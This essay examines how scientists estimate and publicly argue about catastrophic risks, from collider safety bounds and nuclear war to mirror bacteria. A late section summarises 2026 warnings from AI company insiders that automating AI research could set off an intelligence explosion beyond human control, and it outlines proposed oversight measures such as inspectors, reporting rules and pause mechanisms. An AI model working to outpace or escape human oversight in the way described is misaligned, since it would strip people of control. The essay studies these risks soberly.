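In 2000, the US Energy Department started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, which smashed gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of "strange matter" that would swallow ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, and the collider would have to be able to make one. Physicists had theoretical arguments against all three, which most of their colleagues found convincing.

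Two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions somewhat like the collider's, without destroying it. Brookhaven commissioned a team led by Wit Busza, which used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper bound on the risk. A panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode. It put the chance that ten years of experiments would quickly destroy the Earth at less than 1 in 50 million, and called this bound safe.

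The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked what the bound would mean if the true risk were as high as it allowed. About 6 billion people were alive, so the expected number of deaths would be:

1/50,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

Kent then imagined that the collider was certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He thought it clear that no government would have approved it, and guessed that most people would draw the line at about ten deaths or fewer. He also argued that a society should dislike risking a vast loss at least as much as suffering a certain loss of the same expected size. If so, the bound was not good enough on its own.

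Busza's team calculated several bounds on the risk, depending on how cautious its assumptions were. The most cautious bound in its revised paper was 1 in 100,000, which gives 60,000 expected deaths. The team had first called a bound of 1 in 10,000 comfortable, which would give 600,000 expected deaths. Kent's multiplication is right in each case, though until 2015 his paper overstated the team's most cautious figures by a factor of two.

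In 2015 he also guessed why good physicists could have been comfortable with a 1-in-10,000 risk. They may have been reassured by the Moon's survival. If the collider were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would have had almost no chance of surviving. But if the collider had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, cosmic rays would have made only about one such strangelet on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping altogether. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size. The CERN panel made a similar mistake when it wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. At the panel's own upper bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

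### Five rules and one collider

Kent compared the collider with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted designers to keep reducing the risk from a waste site until the most exposed people faced less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm each year. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people, so the policy allows about 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by 6 billion people gives a limit of roughly 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year for an accident that kills everyone.

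That calculation ignores everyone who would have lived later. Kent thought their lives mattered as much as ours, and made a crude estimate of how many there could be. If 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each, and humanity lasts another billion years, then:

10<sup>10</sup> people × 10<sup>9</sup> years ÷ 10<sup>2</sup> years per life = 10<sup>17</sup> lives

That is roughly 10 million times as many people as are alive now, so the limit falls by the same factor, to about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> a year. At the CERN panel's bound, the expected loss rises from 120 lives to 2 billion.

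The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison with nuclear waste depends on how one reads the British policy, whose limit applied to the individuals most at risk. At the CERN panel's bound, the collider raised each person's annual risk of death by at most 1 in 500 million, or 1/500 of the waste limit. Kent accepted that most people ignore personal risks of about this size, such as shark attacks, but argued that a risk can be trivial for each person and still serious for society if everyone would die at once.

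Officials at CERN and Brookhaven also discussed an "asteroid test", which would allow an artificial risk of extinction if it were smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. He knew thoughtful people who found the test reasonable, but he couldn't see why one danger would justify adding another, easily avoidable one. People would have little sympathy for an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year and defended itself by saying that everyone dies eventually.

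| Rule | Largest chance allowed each year | The collider at the CERN panel's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's own risk of death rises by more than one in a million | 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> | 500 times under the limit |
| Smaller than the risk from asteroids (strict version) | 1 in 10<sup>9</sup> | 2 times over |
| Less than one expected death in ten years | 1 in 60 billion | 120 times over |
| As strict as nuclear waste policy, counting people alive now | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 million times over |
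| As strict as nuclear waste policy, counting future people too | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> | 20 trillion times over |

The physics is the same in every row. None of these rules accounts for the experiment's benefits, and Kent conceded that a small chance of a discovery that saved many lives might offset a small chance of disaster. But that would be an argument for taking the risk, whereas Brookhaven had told the public that there was no risk worth mentioning.

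### If the theory is right, the risk is zero

Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Busza's team took the criticism better and rewrote its paper. In the new version, the team declined to say what risk would be acceptable and stressed that the theoretical arguments were enough to exclude a catastrophe.

This is a serious reply, because if the theory is right, the true risk is zero and the figure of 120 deaths reflects only the limits of the evidence from exploding stars. Kent agreed, and did not try to assess the theoretical case. He objected that physicists had presented the bounds as sufficient without it, and that the government had approved the collider partly on that basis. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised paper.

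How far to trust the theory is a separate problem. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it has no mistakes. The full risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, but has a 1-in-100 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a million. The total chance is then about 1 in 100 million, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, cites error rates of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for papers in other sciences. A safety case that hostile readers have checked repeatedly should have a lower error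 rate. But nobody can be confident that the chance of a mistake is as low as 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>, so no experiment with a conceivable route to disaster could be shown to meet Kent's strictest limit. A usable rule must also specify how good the safety argument has to be and who should check it.

### Reviewers with a stake in the experiment

Johnson doubts that anyone suitable is available to check. He studied the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN started in 2008 and which critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. By CERN's own count, half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. Johnson writes that the other half are largely their friends and acquaintances. All five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division. One of them co-wrote the main technical paper with a physicist who was about to start a visiting post at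 CERN.

The safety argument also kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN then argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. In 2004 a pioneer of evaporation theory expressed doubts, and CERN then commissioned the 2008 paper. The paper argued that some black holes would grow too slowly to matter and that the survival of certain dense stars ruled out the rest. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, later called these reviews' conclusion "foregone", though he thought people were entitled to see the arguments.

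Johnson shows that nobody outside the field could judge when CERN's safety work was good enough. He doesn't claim that the LHC is dangerous, and a changing argument can even be a good sign, since CERN responded to new physics by doing more work. The wording of the conclusion also became stronger as it moved up the organisation. The technical paper found no risk "of any significance whatsoever", the safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and CERN's science policy committee called the group's report proof.

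CERN's physicists had learned from RHIC to avoid putting a number on the risk. The laboratory's chief scientific officer said officials had instructions to describe the probability as zero, not as very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees said the risk was no more than 1 in 50 million, Ellis contacted him and obtained a statement that he had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk. Johnson thinks physicists avoided numbers because people who hear a number will ask what chance of destroying the Earth is acceptable. They didn't quantify the benefits either. Physicists admitted that their field gives investors no return and defended it as a search for fundamental truth, which nobody can enter in a cost-benefit calculation.

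The judges Johnson would trust with such cases can't check the physics either, but they can ask who wrote the safety review, what its authors stood to lose, and how many debatable assumptions its argument needs. This would help them identify a bad review process, but not decide how much risk to allow.

### Compton's three in a million

Scientists sometimes refuse to give a probability for the better reason that they cannot calculate one. The Manhattan Project physicists who concluded that an atomic explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere never put a number on the risk. In their report, they acknowledged a "distant probability" that the process was more complicated than they had assumed, and recommended more work. Kent thinks they refuted the danger fairly definitively, but Seth Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, reads the report as finding the danger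 unlikely without ruling it out.

Even so, a number reached the public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She reported that he would have stopped the bomb test if the calculated chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation to support this, and in 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

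The estimate was probably worthless, but the three-in-a-million limit still matters because it seems to be the risk that a leader of the project considered tolerable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. Many people might have accepted this to end a war that had already killed tens of millions, but the project was secret, so nobody could ask them. Kent found no sign that the interview caused any controversy in 1959. But by then people knew that the disaster hadn't happened, so their reaction is weak evidence of what they would have thought beforehand.

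### Deterrence has deaths on both sides

The estimated risk from nuclear weapons is far larger than that from any collider. Baum reviews the few estimates of the chance of nuclear war, including one by the engineer Martin Hellman. He put the annual chance of a war between Russia and the United States arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at between 2 in 10,000 and 5 in 1,000. Even at the bottom of that range, and counting only the 360 million people who die directly in the Rutgers team's largest scenario, the expected toll would be 72,000 deaths a year, compared with 12 for the collider at the CERN panel's bound.

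Supporters of deterrence can consistently accept the first risk and reject the second, because they believe that nuclear weapons prevent other wars. Baum argues that the two sides in the disarmament debate usually argue about different effects. Campaigners for disarmament say that nuclear weapons make war more severe, and their opponents say that the weapons make it less frequent. Both can be right, so someone has to estimate the size of each effect to compare them.

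Suppose a conventional world war would kill 70 million people, about as many as the Second World War did. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion, mostly through famine, nuclear weapons must make major wars about 70 times rarer to save lives on average. If a nuclear war would cause no famine and kill 360 million, they need only make major wars about five times rarer. The dispute over soot therefore affects whether deterrence is worth its risks. Nobody has a good estimate of how much rarer nuclear weapons make major wars.

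Baum makes a similar point about keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice. In his model, the yearly rate of nuclear war is the sum of two products:

(provocations × chance that one leads to a deliberate first strike) + (false alarms × chance that one leads to a launch)

Keeping nuclear weapons on high alert may lower the risk of deliberate attack, by making a surprise attack less likely to succeed, and raise the risk of accidental war, by making a mistaken launch easier. Which effect is larger is a factual question, but the evidence is very poor. Baum and two colleagues estimated the annual chance that a false alarm would start a war between Russia and the United States, and one of their ranges ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20.

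Better figures would improve these decisions but not settle them. Someone who follows the Catholic bishops may refuse to fire on cities even if threatening to do so saves lives on average. Someone who cares most about civilisation's survival may prefer ten small wars to one enormous one. Baum's change of mind shows how much such choices matter. In 2015 he compared the two risks and favoured rapid disarmament because of nuclear winter. By 2018 he was no longer convinced, partly because he had not considered how each kind of war might affect civilisation in the very long run.

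He also found that officials rarely ask for this kind of analysis. He thinks analysts should spend less time improving their models and more time persuading officials to use them. He admits that analysts tend to assume, or hope, that officials share their ethical outlook as well as their methods. An official who adopts a model that minimises expected deaths also adopts a moral position.

### Whose catastrophe?

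Values can enter even earlier, when researchers decide what to call a catastrophe. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021) while working in the field, she at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and he at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

They mainly criticised Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology and extinction in a nuclear war are both existential catastrophes.

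Cremer and Kemp trace this to three beliefs:

- Technology should enable people to become something better than human (transhumanism).
- The best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding happy people makes the world better (total utilitarianism).
- In at least some situations, the effects of a choice on the distant future matter most (strong longtermism).

Cremer and Kemp think few people accept transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism together. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. Existential risk researchers are also concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from technology billionaires. This is suggestive evidence, but Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody has asked the wider public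 about transhumanism, so their claim is partly a guess.

How existential catastrophe is defined can affect policy. If permanent stagnation counts as a catastrophe, giving up a dangerous technology for good can look as bad as the disaster it was meant to prevent. Cremer and Kemp think this is one reason researchers who feared AI often recommended making it safer but seldom stopping it. Ord's more neutral definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, doesn't name a goal, but somebody still has to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp propose studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of what future to aim for, and putting policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

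Longtermist reasoning can also favour restricting technology. Counting future lives made Kent's limit on the acceptable risk from colliders 10 million times stricter. Kent wanted policy to follow the majority's view on whether future lives count, but thought nobody yet knew what that view was.

Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, as opposition to slavery was when only a small minority held it. But they argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to rely on a single one that few people share. Critics argue from the same uncertainty that all groups may get more of what they want if each concentrates on what it cares about most than if every field had the same mix of views. Very few people work on extinction, and people with more common values already dominate almost every other field.

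Critics also fear that democratic control would end work on neglected risks. Citizens who controlled the field's money might well move it from engineered viruses or AI to problems they knew better. Cremer and Kemp reply with surveys in which the public strongly supports action on climate change and opposes the use of nuclear weapons. But the public is already familiar with those dangers. Nobody has tested whether citizens in control of the money would keep funding work on the unfamiliar risks that worry the critics.

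These replies work much better as a defense of unpopular research than of unpopular policies. A donor who pays for a study of engineered viruses imposes very little on anyone else. In a 2019 essay, Bostrom considered what it would take to survive if some future invention made mass destruction easy. One possibility he described was for everyone on Earth to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor. The danger was hypothetical, but the essay listed policy implications. Even if he is right about the danger, the people who would have to wear the tags would still have a claim to refuse them.

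## How scientists take part

Scientists have tried to influence decisions about extreme risks in four main ways. Some advise governments in confidence. Some criticise policy in public. Some agree to restrict their own research. Others protest from inside the organisation they think is creating the danger.

### Inside advisers and the atomic bomb

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. In May 1945, with Germany defeated, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise him on atomic policy. The physicists Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi formed its scientific panel. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, describes the panel as the connection between scientists and policy makers. On 2 June, just after the committee recommended dropping the bomb on Japan without warning,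 Compton briefed staff at the project's Chicago laboratory on its findings.

Seven of the Chicago staff, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished a reply nine days later. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. They also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust any later American proposal to control the weapon. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the Allied nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use it with the approval of those nations and of the American public.

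Franck's group also had an argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. In that case the arms race would begin as soon as the world learned that the bomb worked, so the United States should hide it for as long as possible and build up a stockpile. Either way, they concluded, a sudden attack was a mistake. Compton sent the report on with a note complaining that it ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. This wasn't quite fair, because the group had written that the long-term damage might outweigh the American lives saved, though they hadn't tried to estimate how many.

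The panel answered on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It reported that scientists disagreed, but the panel itself could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and ask how they could all cooperate. The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June that the attack should go ahead without warning, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The committee weakened the advice about Russia, deciding that President Truman should only mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviet leaders at their next meeting. The panel therefore had much more influence where its advice matched what officials already planned.

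Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and served on Franck's committee, then tried to reach Truman directly. The first draft of his petition, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and gathered 59 signatures. Szilard softened it to win more support, and 69 colleagues signed the final version with him on 17 July. In that version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) accepted that the bomb might be necessary, but only if the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

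The petition had to go through the army. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, when Truman was still abroad, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The Allies had published surrender terms on 26 July, which Japan rejected, but the terms did not mention the emperor's future or an atomic bomb. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

Neither the panel nor Szilard clearly spoke for most of the scientists. In July, Compton had 150 members of the Chicago laboratory polled. The most popular choice, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest.

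An army censor later changed the Franck Report's statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" into a remark about considerations of military tactics. The removed claim was about who should decide and revealed nothing about how to build a bomb. The archive also holds two later lists that sort the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents online, infers that officials used the lists to punish signers, which is plausible but not proven by the lists alone.

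The scientists did better after the war, when they were free to speak. In autumn 1945 many of them lobbied Congress and the press against a bill that would have given the military a large part in running atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge instead. The decision was now made by politicians in an open vote, and several of them already wanted civilian control. The scientists did not get the international agreement that Franck's group had cared about most.

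### Public critics and nuclear winter

In 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan publicised nuclear winter without needing secret information. They worked from published estimates of arsenals and from models of how dust affects a planet's climate. They weren't complete outsiders, though. Turco worked for a defence contractor, and Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at a NASA research centre whose managers had made the team withdraw a conference talk in 1982.

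Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, was already famous for his television series *Cosmos*. In April 1983 about 100 scientists reviewed the team's draft at a closed meeting. The public campaign began on 30 October, when Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers. The organisers, who had hired a public relations firm, then held a two-day conference in Washington with a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. *Science* published the technical paper on 23 December, almost two months after *Parade*.

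Sagan also proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers cut their arsenals by roughly 90% or more, to below the number of warheads that might be enough to cause a climatic catastrophe. He suggested that this threshold was somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The threshold was among his most useful claims for campaigners but also among the least supported. The amount of soot would depend on which targets burned as well as on the number of warheads, and the team's model had no oceans or winds. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included winds and found much milder cooling, though still enough to threaten harvests.

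Congress required the Pentagon to respond to the science on nuclear winter. In March 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, accepted that nuclear winter was possible, though very uncertain. He concluded that it strengthened the case for deterrence and the planned missile shield known as the Strategic Defense Initiative, which were already government policy, so he could accept the science without giving up any warheads.

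Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of nuclear winter research, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), found little sign that the research changed American weapons policy. Paul Rubinson, another historian, thinks Ronald Reagan's administration weakened the effect of the research by using it to support its own plans. There is some evidence, however, that the research did influence policy. Reagan told an interviewer in 1985 that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no winners. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that Soviet and American work on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and the number of warheads worldwide began falling around the same time.

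Gorbachev's account of his own motives, given long afterwards, isn't strong evidence that the nuclear winter finding influenced him. A failing economy and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which had shown him what radiation could do, also gave him reasons to seek arms control. But his claim is more believable because his close adviser, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, helped organise the Soviet research on nuclear winter. If the finding did influence arms control, it probably did so more through Velikhov than through American newspapers.

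### Self-regulators at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on some of these experiments until they understood the risks better. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied, although the letter had no legal force.

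About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary care, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They still ruled out a few kinds of work, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Many participants had resisted strict rules until lawyers at an evening session explained that laboratories might be liable if someone got hurt.

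The scientists' recommendations influenced policy on the risk unusually directly. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research in the United States, turned them into detailed guidelines for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

They achieved this partly by narrowing the question. The organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and Berg later defended this as necessary for agreement on laboratory safety. He may have been right, but the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme at about that time to make weapons with the same techniques, and no rule about sealed laboratories would have stopped it.

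### The warning against mirror life

The 2024 warning about mirror life came at a much earlier stage of research than the review of the H5N1 papers. Many of life's molecules can take either of two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

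Nobody has made mirror bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that making them might become possible within a decade or so, and published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the warning. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly and they could make long-lasting drugs. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the lead writers, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up.

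Scientists and funders discussed the warning at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025 and at the University of Manchester in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. Most participants agreed that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, but they disagreed about how far research towards one should go. One difficult case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. It could produce mirror drugs cheaply, but it is one of the most difficult parts of a mirror cell to build. Some chemists thought banning it would sacrifice real medicines to prevent a distant danger. When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reset its Doomsday Clock in January 2026, it wrote that the international community still had no plan for the risk.

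Scientists have had to give up little so far because of the warning, since almost nobody is close to making a mirror cell and no industry depends on one. This makes now a good time to agree on a limit, but scientists' response so far is weak evidence of whether they would respect one if they had to give up much more.

### Insiders at the AI companies

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace this work. They wrote that each company and country was under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

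The protest was unusual because several leaders of AI companies signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They had access to unreleased models and internal plans that outside critics could not see. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only the week before.

Employees at the biggest AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to prepare ways of slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow it yet, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The headline of Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, therefore overstates the request. Because the request was limited to preparation, people could sign even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI was or when to act, and companies could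 support the letter without changing anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, although senior people at both had signed.

In September Amodei went further and called on the industry to limit its pace. He also asked the government for a limited exemption from competition law so that companies could cooperate, according to the Greek news report *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI* (Reporter.gr). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Two days after the call, Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Trump then wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. In the Semafor article *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's wish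 to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

On 28 September, 22 researchers published a fuller account of the danger, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and they wrote in their own names, not their employers' (Qubit, *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói*, 2026).

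Their argument begins with AI systems that do research as well as experts. One company's computers could then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and each better model would add to that number. But each discovery tends to be harder to make than the last. The researchers compare these two effects using the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles.

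- If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty wins and progress fades.
- If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate.
- If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating for as long as *r* stays there.

Estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

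Other obstacles might well hinder an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and the evidence is mixed on whether this would hold AI back. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and nobody has direct evidence of how much that would slow an explosion. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues discuss all of these obstacles and claim only that an intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence so far. Their case for acting depends more on how bad the outcome could be than on showing that it is likely.

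The researchers want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast that research is progressing and what has gone wrong, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. Independent inspectors might work there, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. The researchers also want governments to develop ways to pause particular work in data centres, check that rivals are keeping any agreement to slow down, and write emergency plans. They acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

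Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported on the paper for Axios the day it appeared. The next day, Trump and six companies signed their accord. It came too soon for the paper to have caused it, and it was voluntary, whereas the researchers had asked governments to consider requirements. A week after the paper appeared, Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, writes that the job also covers broad discussions of domestic technology and the economy.

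The insiders have had more success with their own employers than with the government. Amodei and Altman have promised embedded evaluators, but both already ran their companies, and ordinary employees who signed the letter had no such power.

### Do scientists speak beyond their competence?

After Asilomar, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. He thought they were making public policy in private, on issues that went far beyond their technical knowledge.

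Some scientists agreed with this objection in 1945. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, Szilard (1945) sent a copy of his petition to Teller, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. Teller declined to circulate it and later recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists had no business using their prestige to influence political decisions. Yet less than a month earlier, Oppenheimer had signed the panel's recommendation to use the bomb, in which Compton and colleagues said they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social or military problems. As in this case, people seem to notice such overreach mainly in scientists they disagree with.

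The predictions in the Franck Report give some idea of the limits of scientists' knowledge. Franck's group expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Groves, who had access to the same secrets, had expected it to take perhaps 20 years. Franck's group was worse at predicting public opinion. They pointed to polls in which Americans opposed using poison gas, and thought it far from certain that the public would support atomic attacks on civilians. In August 1945, a Gallup poll found that 85% of Americans approved of the bombings. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Franck's group was imagining people who understood the weapon and were deciding beforehand, while Gallup asked people who knew little about radiation and had just seen the war end.

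Franck's group had a claim to be heard, whether or not its members were good at politics, because they were, as they put it, a few citizens aware of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". Someone who discovers a fire should warn others even if he knows nothing about fighting fires. Szilard told Teller that his own petition rested on purely moral considerations. People didn't need to know physics to agree with it, and any American could have signed it if the government had disclosed that the bomb existed.

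This argument is a much better defense of scientists who give warnings than of scientists who recommend policies. Sagan was an expert on how soot affects sunlight, but not on how many warheads a country needs to deter an enemy. Chan and colleagues include legal scholars, economists and a philosopher, which partly addresses the problem. They can give better advice on laws than 22 computer scientists could, but nobody chose them to decide how much delay to medical progress to accept for safety.

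### Careers, funding and shares

Scientists may also have something to gain from the policies they help set. At Asilomar they accepted limits on their own experiments but kept control of the rules. When Congress considered several bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977, many molecular biologists lobbied against them, and none passed.

AI employees have much more money at stake. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are together worth nearly $6 trillion, according to Reporter.gr, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both filed to sell shares to the public. Today's leaders might keep their lead if every company had to slow down at once, and warning that a product may soon replace the world's best researchers also helps to advertise it.

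David Sacks, Trump's adviser, made this objection to the company leaders in September. In posts and remarks collected in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, he accused them of wanting to form a cartel and said their motives were not purely altruistic. He also said that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, was not independent because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

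As in the dispute over soot, having a motive doesn't make someone wrong, and almost everyone in this argument has one. Sacks is an investor himself, and the Pentagon officials who dismissed Sagan had weapons programmes to protect. If governments ignored every scientist with a stake, they would lose most of the people who understand the danger. A better test is what scientists would have to give up if their own advice were followed. Adamala gave up a line of research. The AI researchers recommend inspections and reporting rules that would burden their employers, though large companies can bear that burden more easily than small rivals.

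The signers have more trouble answering Sacks's point that companies can slow down without anyone's permission, because the signers keep building the systems they warn about. They can reply that if one careful company stopped, a less careful one would overtake it. That may be true, but people at every company can say it. Scientists would be more convincing if they got their company to promise publicly to slow down on stated terms once its rivals did, because they would then have something to lose if the government took their advice.

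### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

In a 2017 experiment with more than 1,200 Americans, John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether scientists lose credibility when they call for action. Each person read a social media post in which an invented climate scientist either only reported a finding or also called for action. People generally found him just as credible when he urged action on climate change or limits on emissions from coal power stations. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations. The experiment measured first impressions of one stranger, so it can't show what happens after years of campaigning.

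Taking sides in an election seems to be riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In an experiment the following year with more than 4,000 Americans, Floyd Zhang showed the endorsement to some of the participants. It greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal and made them 38% less likely to ask for its articles about Covid-19. Biden supporters' views of the journal hardly changed.

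These studies suggest that the public mostly tolerates scientists who argue for a policy, but that trust can fall when the policy is unpopular or when they back a political party. In a survey of 68 countries published in 2025, about half of respondents thought scientists should be more involved in making policy. None of this research tested warnings about extinction, which are harder to check and may be harder to believe.

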